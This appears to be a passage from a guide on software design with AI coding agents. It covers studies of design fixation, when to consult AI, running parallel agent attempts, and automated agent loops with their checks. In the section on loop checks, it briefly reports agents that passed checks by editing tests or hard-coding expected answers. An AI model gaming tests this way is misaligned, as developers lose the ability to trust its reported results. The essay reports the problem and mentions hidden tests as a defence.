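Whether AI causes design fixation is easier to test outside software. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot's avatar. All the participants saw the same example avatar first. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to work without help, 20 to use Google's image search and 20 to use the image generator Midjourney.

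The example had 14 distinctive features. Two raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of these reappeared in each sketch, and a higher share meant more fixation. The researchers also measured how many sketches each person made, how many different types the sketches covered, and how rare each type was among the other participants.

Both kinds of help increased fixation. The study's estimates correspond to about 3.3 copied features per sketch without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with AI. There is strong evidence that AI users copied more than people without help. The gap between AI and image search is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so the experiment provides little evidence that AI increases fixation more than image search does.

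The researchers estimated a 98% probability that image search reduced the number of sketches, compared with 76% for AI. The evidence that it reduced variety was also stronger for image search than for AI. Some of the loss came from time spent looking at images instead of drawing. AI users still produced sketches that were slightly less original than those of people without help.

The fixation score counts only features of the researchers' example, so it doesn't measure fixation on the AI's images. In interviews and drawings, the researchers also found what they call fixation displacement, in which people moved away from the example but then became fixed on Midjourney's images. A developer could likewise use an agent to get away from a familiar design and then become fixed on the agent's design.

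### What later studies found

Later results conflict. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) cites design experiments by Hou and colleagues (2025) in which AI improved creative performance while people were generating ideas. In video recordings, the improvement was associated with less fixation. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on an AI sketching tool for designers, also calls the evidence contradictory. It considers making generated images less finished as one remedy. With a coding agent, the equivalent would be asking for an outline instead of working code.

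*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated product ideas were slightly better on average and far more likely to be among the best, but less varied. Generating more ideas covered more of those that people had come up with, though some kinds remained hard for the models to produce. A developer who wants one good design may benefit from AI-generated ideas, particularly if they add a design of a kind that models seldom produce.

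It also matters whether the AI asks people questions about their ideas or makes suggestions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared the two. People's ideas were more diverse after the questions than before. Suggestions constrained or inspired people, depending on the task. After sketching two export designs, a developer could therefore ask the agent to question the *need* before it proposes anything, still without showing it the sketches.

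### Asking the AI before or after thinking alone

*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of working alone before using AI. Sixty people were asked to come up with arguments supporting a health claim, such as that urine does not help a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write at least three arguments of their own before they could use it.

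| Average per person | AI from the start | Own ideas first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 | 0.063 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| Diversity of a person's ideas | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | 0.19 |

People who started with the AI had ideas closer to the AI's, and this was the only clear difference in the ideas themselves. It is partly a result of the set-up, since the other group wrote three of their ideas before seeing any of the AI's. That group also spent about two minutes longer on the task, which may explain why it had more ideas, if the difference in number is real.

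The null result for diversity is the finding most relevant to design options. Thinking alone first did not make people's ideas more different from one another, and the small difference went the other way. The experiment supports the claim that early AI use makes people's ideas more like the AI's, but it does not show that the AI narrows the range of ideas each person has.

Starting with the AI also lowered people's confidence in their own creativity, which fell from 5.1 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale during the task. It hardly changed among those who had thought alone first.

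A larger experiment seems to support using a language model early. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 148 teams of three students invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Each team had 15 minutes to gather ideas, 15 to choose the best and develop them, and 10 to review the result. The researchers randomly varied when teams could use the model. Four experts rated the proposals without knowing which teams had written them.

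| Access to the AI | Creativity rating | Ideas written down before choosing | Proposals submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| While gathering ideas | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 |
| While choosing | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

Teams that had the AI while gathering ideas did significantly better than teams that had it while choosing (p = 0.018), although the difference is not significant under the strictest corrections for multiple comparisons. Having the AI while choosing did not detectably improve the average rating over having no AI.

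The late teams gained little from their 15 minutes of thinking alone, which seems to count against designing first, but they only got the AI once they were supposed to be choosing. Huang and colleagues argue that what matters is whether new ideas arrive before people compare their options. A late idea tends to go straight into the result without having to compete with the others, as an early one would. If so, the result doesn't conflict with that of Qin and colleagues, whose participants all used the AI before making any choice. The experiment can't fully separate this explanation from the effect of elapsed time, and the AI's standing instructions also differed between stages.

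For the export feature, this suggests asking the agent for designs after sketching some but before choosing one. A developer who asks for other designs after settling on nightly reports has less time and less reason to compare them carefully.

Teams with early access wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 among teams without AI, so the model partly replaced their thinking even as it improved their results. Only 5% of the text submitted by teams with late access matched anything from before they had access, compared with 22% for teams without AI. Writing ideas down did not stop people from dropping them once a model offered finished ones. A developer's two rough lines about a nightly schedule will look poor beside an agent's polished page, which is another reason to ask the agent for short descriptions.

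In another group, every AI answer came with a warning that the output was only a starting point. These teams copied less from the AI, but the experts did not rate their work detectably higher.

### How far the evidence reaches software

All of these experiments involved sketches, arguments or product ideas, and the practitioners who recommend designing software before prompting draw on their own experience. Research on AI in software design is scarce. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 0.92% of the classified studies, dating from 2017 to early 2024, concerned design. The 291 ChatGPT conversations that Wang and colleagues collected from GitHub show how developers use a model for design, but not what would have happened if they had sketched something first.

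The closest evidence from programming is Saghi and colleagues' finding about students who worked out their own ideas first. This evidence is indirect because the students chose how to work. The flight-planning experiment did not test thinking alone before seeing a suggestion either.

A fair test would randomly assign developers to sketch two designs before prompting or to prompt immediately, with the same total time. It would need a third group that immediately asks the agent for several designs, because any benefit of sketching first might come from seeking several designs rather than from thinking without the agent. The researchers would then count the designs each developer seriously considered and have experts judge the design each developer chose.

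### Objections to designing first

Developers who work alone may fixate on their own first design, as the students who began without an example did in the University of Michigan study. Sketching two designs is meant to counter this, but the second helps only if the developer would choose it under some circumstances. If they can't name any, asking the agent before deciding becomes more important.

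Beginners may not know enough to sketch a design. Someone who has never scheduled a job can't propose nightly reports, but they can describe two experiences for the customer, such as receiving a file later or finding it already there, and each points to a different design. They can then ask the agent how software usually provides each experience before asking what to build. They will still depend on the agent's account of the advantages and drawbacks, so a colleague's opinion may be more useful than a third sketch.

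The practice also takes time, and coding agents have weakened Ousterhout's original reply to this objection. An hour of design is short compared with a week of programming, but not compared with the ten minutes an agent might take. The hour is now worth spending only if it saves enough work later, when the team has to maintain the design or move customers to another one. It probably won't for a standard database change or a routine page, and Mukherjee recommends leaving such work to the AI.

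A more serious objection is that developers can learn more by building something than by planning it. Böckeler doubts that developers should write extensive specifications in advance, because small steps have proved the best way to stay in control. A quick trial of the export might show that one badly written query causes nearly all the delay. The report could take five seconds once that query is fixed, and the customers would need none of the four designs.

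Short sketches leave room for such discoveries, and the developer can use the note about what would decide between them to choose what to try first. Prototypes also carry a risk. Böckeler admits to becoming attached to large pieces of AI-generated code and trying to repair them when she could have thrown them away, even though they had taken her little work. A developer may get attached to a half-working background job in the same way, and will find it easier to give up if the nightly schedule is already written down.

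## Delegating several attempts and comparing them

A developer who compares sketches has to guess how each design would behave. Because producing code with agents takes little effort, the developer can instead delegate several complete versions, run them and keep one. For the failing export, they could download the largest customer's report from a version with a background job and one that prepares reports overnight. They could then judge the nightly schedule as working software instead of as two rough lines beside a polished proposal. If this works, delegation gives developers more designs to choose from than closely reviewing a single version does.

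### The case for staying outside the agent's process

Some developers also think close involvement leaves people with little real choice. In an online discussion of Fred Hebert's essay *AI: Where in the Loop Should Humans Go?* (2025), a commenter who works on an autonomous agent called Kwaak argued that people belong after the loop. The commenter wrote that being in the middle of "something else's thought process" turns a person into "a tool without any real agency". The five rounds of review on the export feature fit this description fairly well, since the agent's code prompted every question the developer asked. But the commenter admitted that Kwaak's work still needs careful reading, and wondered whether review would become more tedious as mistakes became rarer and harder to spot.

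Hebert warns in his essay against turning people into monitors, who watch a tool and then judge whether it did a good job. His warning applies to a developer who approves every step, but also to one who accepts or rejects a single finished feature, so it is not an argument for stepping outside the loop. He prefers tools that offer "information and options" to tools that make assertions or impose constraints. By that standard, several finished versions are better than one, provided they really are different.

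Other advocates of delegation mostly focus on checking a solution. In *My Robot Army* (2026), Conor Bronsdon advises developers to "stop reading diffs", the lists of changed lines that they traditionally review. Bronsdon has models from different companies review each other's code, and steps in only where a decision needs human judgement. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a team that goes further and has agents work from specifications and test scenarios with no human review. Neither approach produces a second design unless someone asks for one.

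### How parallel attempts work

Agents editing the same files at the same time would overwrite each other's work. Current tools avoid this with worktrees, a feature of the version-control system Git. A worktree is a separate folder with its own copy of the files and its own branch, but it shares the project's history with the main copy. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, Claude Code also blocks an agent in a worktree from editing the main copy. New worktrees start from the project's default branch unless the developer changes a setting. Every attempt at the export feature would therefore start with the same queue for welcome emails.

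The tools differ in who compares the results. Cursor's *Worktrees* describes the code editor's `/best-of-n` command, which gives one task to several models, each in its own worktree, and lets the developer pick a winner. A parent agent comments on the versions first, which is convenient but could anchor the developer's judgement. For OpenAI's Codex, *Command line options* lists a setting that runs one to four attempts at a task in the cloud. OpenAI announced multiple attempts as a way to "explore possible solutions and pick the best approach".

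Other tools compare the attempts for the developer. Coder's *Best of N* describes how Mux, a tool for running multiple agents, starts several sub-agents on the same question and then combines their answers into one. Mux also does some analysis beforehand and shares it with all the sub-agents, which saves work but could lead them all to see the problem the same way. One sample prompt in Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) has Claude Code explore three solutions to each bug and a judge agent review them. A developer who uses such a prompt may get a better fix without learning what the other two solutions were.

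Developers disagree about whether repeating a request is worthwhile. On Cursor's forum, one user said that running the same prompt several times with the same model is redundant because the results would be "highly similar". Another replied that models can take very different approaches to hard tasks.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Both users could be right, depending on how often the agent picks the same design. Suppose each attempt independently uses a particular design with probability *p*. All *n* attempts then use that design with probability *p*ⁿ, so at least one uses a different design with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ.

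| Chance of the usual design (*p*) | Another design in 3 attempts | In 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3% | 5% | 10% | 230 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 41% | 65% | 22 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 92% | 99% | 5 |

A value near 0.9 is realistic for some choices. Ong and Vikati found that three identical runs agreed on a tool 73% of the time, which matches *p* = 0.9 if that value applied to every request (0.9³ = 0.729). They counted products, not designs, so the value for designs may well be higher.

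Using an average *p* also overstates how much repetition helps. If the agent always makes the same choice on half of all requests and does so with probability 0.8 on the rest, the average is still 0.9. But the chance of a second design in five attempts is 34%, rather than the 41% implied by the average, because repeated attempts never produce a second design for the first half.

The formula counts any other design, but a developer may need a particular one. If the agent picks the background job 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other three export designs, five attempts have only a 16% chance of including nightly reports.

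### Do the attempts differ in design or only in detail?

Repeating a request leaves *p* unchanged, since every attempt has the same prompt, model and existing code. Even attempts by different models can have a lot in common. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested an old idea for making software reliable, in which several teams write the same program independently and a vote among the programs' outputs decides each answer. The researchers used five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to write programs from one specification, and 48 of them passed an initial test.

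They then ran all 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The shared faults often involved hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Human programmers showed the same weakness in a 1986 experiment with that specification, so it isn't peculiar to AI. The study measured failures rather than structure, but it suggests how a request could mislead every agent. If the developer's description of the export implies that customers expect an email, all five agents may send one.

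The amount of code or other output is a poor sign of variety. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two agents the same social science question 20 times each and compared them with human research teams. One agent produced 14 to 107 estimates per attempt, and the other 2 to 58. The agents' plans varied much less, covering 14 to 21 combinations of outcomes and immigration measures, compared with 4 to 21 for the human teams.

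Researchers can also compare the code directly. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) uses a measure of code similarity to compare the finished changes from repeated attempts, and Jaccard distance to compare which files were read. Jaccard distance is the number of files read in only one of two attempts, divided by the number read in at least one. If eight files are read in each attempt and six are the same, four of the ten files differ and the distance is 0.4. Neither measure identifies designs. Two versions that both use a background job could score as quite different because they use different libraries, so someone still has to read a short description of each version.

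A detailed specification leaves less room for variety. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents make 90 attempts at building the same application, a shared board where teams post notes about their work. The specification named the main technologies, the type of database and the way to package the application. The attempts still differed in their choice of database component, and this had visible consequences. Packaging failed on the first try in 40 of the 90 attempts, often because the database component would not compile during packaging. Attempts that used another kind of component avoided this fault. Hardly anyone would have predicted this from a sketch, which is a good argument for running the versions.

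### Giving each attempt a different task

Since repetition alone may produce five background jobs, the developer can change something between attempts:

| What changes | Example for the export | Designs it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The need | "Customers want to compare regions" instead of "customers want the file" | Direct queries |
| A constraint | "Use no queue and no scheduled jobs" | Sending rows while the user waits, direct queries |
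| The required structure | "Do the work before the customer asks" | Nightly reports |
| The model | The same request to another company's agent | Hard to predict |

Explicitly asking for different structures has the best evidence behind it. Asking for variety worked in Jangra and Muresan's tests, while switching models added only a little in Amplifying's. Bronsdon uses different models as reviewers to reduce shared blind spots, but acknowledges that they can still make the same mistake.

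Coder distinguishes these two kinds of parallel work in Mux, where "best of" repeats a request and "variants" reuse it with a different focus or scope each time. Coder's examples of variants mostly divide up a job, with one agent reviewing the tests and another the documentation, but a developer could also assign each variant a different design.

The drawback is that the developer has to think of how the attempts should differ. Someone who can write "do the work before the customer asks" is already halfway to the idea of a nightly schedule. A developer with no second idea could ask one agent to list possible structures, then have each one built in a separate worktree. The developer could also tell an agent starting a new attempt which designs to avoid. Describing the background job in one sentence is safer than showing the agent its code, since agents given finished code tend to adopt it.

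Comparing plans before building anything would take even less work. A Cursor 3 user complained that `/best-of-n` did not work with plan mode, saying that plans were often the most valuable result of several attempts. A developer can sort five plans in minutes, and if four of them describe a background job, the developer needs to build only two versions, one with the background job and one from the fifth plan.

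### Automated loops and their checks

In mid-2026, many developers began to automate prompting. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) had already described coding agents as "brute force tools" that can try one solution after another if the goal is clear. For example, an agent can add a database index, time the slow query, remove the index and try another. The method suits problems that have clear success criteria and need a lot of trial and error.

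*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) defines the new loops more precisely, using a "loop specification", a document that a person writes to control the agent from outside its usual cycle of running tools. It contains a trigger that starts the work, a goal, a check, a stopping rule and a memory, usually a file. For the export, the developer might start the loop by hand, set the goal of downloading the largest report without error, check this with an automated download, stop after ten attempts, and have the agent record what it has tried.

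With Claude Code's `/goal` command, a smaller model checks after each turn whether the agent has met the developer's condition. If it hasn't, the agent starts another turn, guided by the smaller model's explanation. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* notes that the smaller model cannot run commands or open files. It judges only what the conversation shows, so the agent has to produce evidence there, such as test results.

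Macedo ranks checks on five levels and classifies 50 published loops by the main check each one used. The examples in the last column apply the levels to the export feature.

| Level | Kind of check | Loops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fixed test with a definite result | 25 | The download finishes without error |
| 2 | A rule about the code or text | 10 | The code follows the team's style rules |
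| 3 | Results from real use, often delayed | 3 | Customers stop complaining |
| 4 | Another model's judgement | 11 | A model rates how easy the code is to maintain |
| 5 | A person's approval | 1 | The developer accepts the design |

Macedo prefers the first two levels because they are objective and can run without a person. That makes sense for checking whether the work is finished, but the most reliable checks may also miss the most when the aim is to choose a design. Only customers' reactions or a person's judgement would probably show that customers dislike waiting for an email, and just four of the 50 loops relied mainly on either.

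Which designs pass depends on what the check requires. If the complete file must arrive within 30 seconds of the click, nightly reports can pass, but a background job can't, because assembling the report takes several minutes. If the file must instead include every sale up to the click, the background job passes and nightly reports fail. Neither check measures how much work a queue creates for the team, so a loop would rate an awkward queue and a simple one equally.

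A check also removes designs before the developer sees them. With *p* = 0.9, five attempts include a second design 41% of the time. If half the attempts with another design fail the check, only 5% of all attempts use another design and pass, and the developer's chance of seeing one falls to 23%. This filtering is useful if the rejected designs were bad. But if the check was wrong, the developer has little reason to suspect it, because they see only the attempts that passed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a loop with a badly specified goal will "pursue the wrong thing efficiently".

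An agent can pass a check without solving the problem. Macedo lists cases where agents edited the test or wrote the expected answer into the code. One defence is a second set of tests that the agent never sees while working. Hidden tests make cheating harder, but they still cover only what their author thought to include.

### Where loops suit the comparison of designs

Loops work best when an existing system defines success. A July 2026 report on a software retreat, published on the site Infrastructure as Code, describes teams translating old COBOL programs into modern languages. They first write tests based on what the old system actually does, and these tests keep agents working in parallel from drifting into incompatible designs. For a new feature, someone has to decide what counts as success. One participant would delegate almost everything, including a system's conceptual model, but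 not the acceptance criteria.

Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, reports good results from using loops to move code between languages, run performance experiments and do research, but little success with code meant to last. Ronacher finds that models respond to each failure by adding another local defence, such as a fallback for bad data, when a better design would make the bad data impossible. A loop repeats this, so the code can look more robust with each round while becoming harder to understand. This is one programmer's experience, and Ronacher calls part of the objection a matter of taste. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a study of how many open-source projects use such loops, describes the loops' effect on results as an open question.

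Macedo advises against loops when the right direction for a new project is unknown, and Anthropic recommends ordinary turn-by-turn prompting to developers who are still "exploring or deciding". But Ronacher's distinction suggests that loops can still be useful in design. Trial versions don't have to last, so agents working in a loop can build one for each export design, and the developer can take more care over the version they keep.

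Macedo proposes judging loops by the cost per accepted change, which is total spending divided by the number of changes that pass verification and survive. This measure can mislead developers who compare several attempts. A developer who builds five export designs and keeps one pays about five times as much per accepted change as one who builds a single design and keeps it, even if the comparison prevented an expensive mistake.

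### Choosing between finished versions

The main objection to building several versions is that reviewing them takes time. If each version of the export changes a dozen files, five versions change 60. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) calls review speed the "natural bottleneck" on running several agents. The engineer Addy Osmani likewise considers human review the limit on how many agents a person can use. He also warns of "cognitive surrender", the temptation to stop having an opinion and accept whatever a loop returns. A developer with 60 files to review may well take the version that the parent agent recommends.

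Finished versions also make it easy to choose by appearance. In Mehta's tests, a general instruction to make the interface look polished raised its visual rating from 3.0 to 4.5 out of 5 without making the application work any better. A developer could easily pass over the best export design because its version looks rough and another has a neat progress bar. Similar versions can give false confidence. In the HiLDe experiment, some participants took near-identical suggestions as evidence that the code was correct.

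Developers can reduce both problems by treating the versions as prototypes and judging them on a few criteria that they write down before opening any of them. For the export, four may be enough:

- how long the largest customer waits for the file
- how recent the figures are
- what happens if the process dies halfway
- which new services the team would have to run

The developer can test the first three by using each prototype and answer the fourth from a short summary of its structure, without reading every line of code that they will probably throw away. The criteria can still be wrong, and a prototype won't show how hard the design will be to maintain in two years. But a person who compares prototypes may notice something the criteria left out, such as how annoying the email is, and add it. An automated check would miss it until someone rewrote the check.

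One bad run is weak evidence against a design. All 40 packaging failures in Mehta's tests disappeared after a single follow-up prompt that described only the symptom. If the nightly version of the export crashes, the developer should let the agent fix the crash before rejecting the idea. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that a few attempts are enough to find a good result, once the developer has excluded those that broke the rules, but that ranking agent set-ups reliably takes tens of runs. Similarly, five prototypes can produce a good export without showing that nightly reports are generally better than background jobs.

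Once the developer has chosen a version, it is the only one they have to read closely. They can also discard that prototype, have the agent rebuild the design in small steps, and review each step. The questions about retries, names and expiring links then improve a design the developer has already compared with others.
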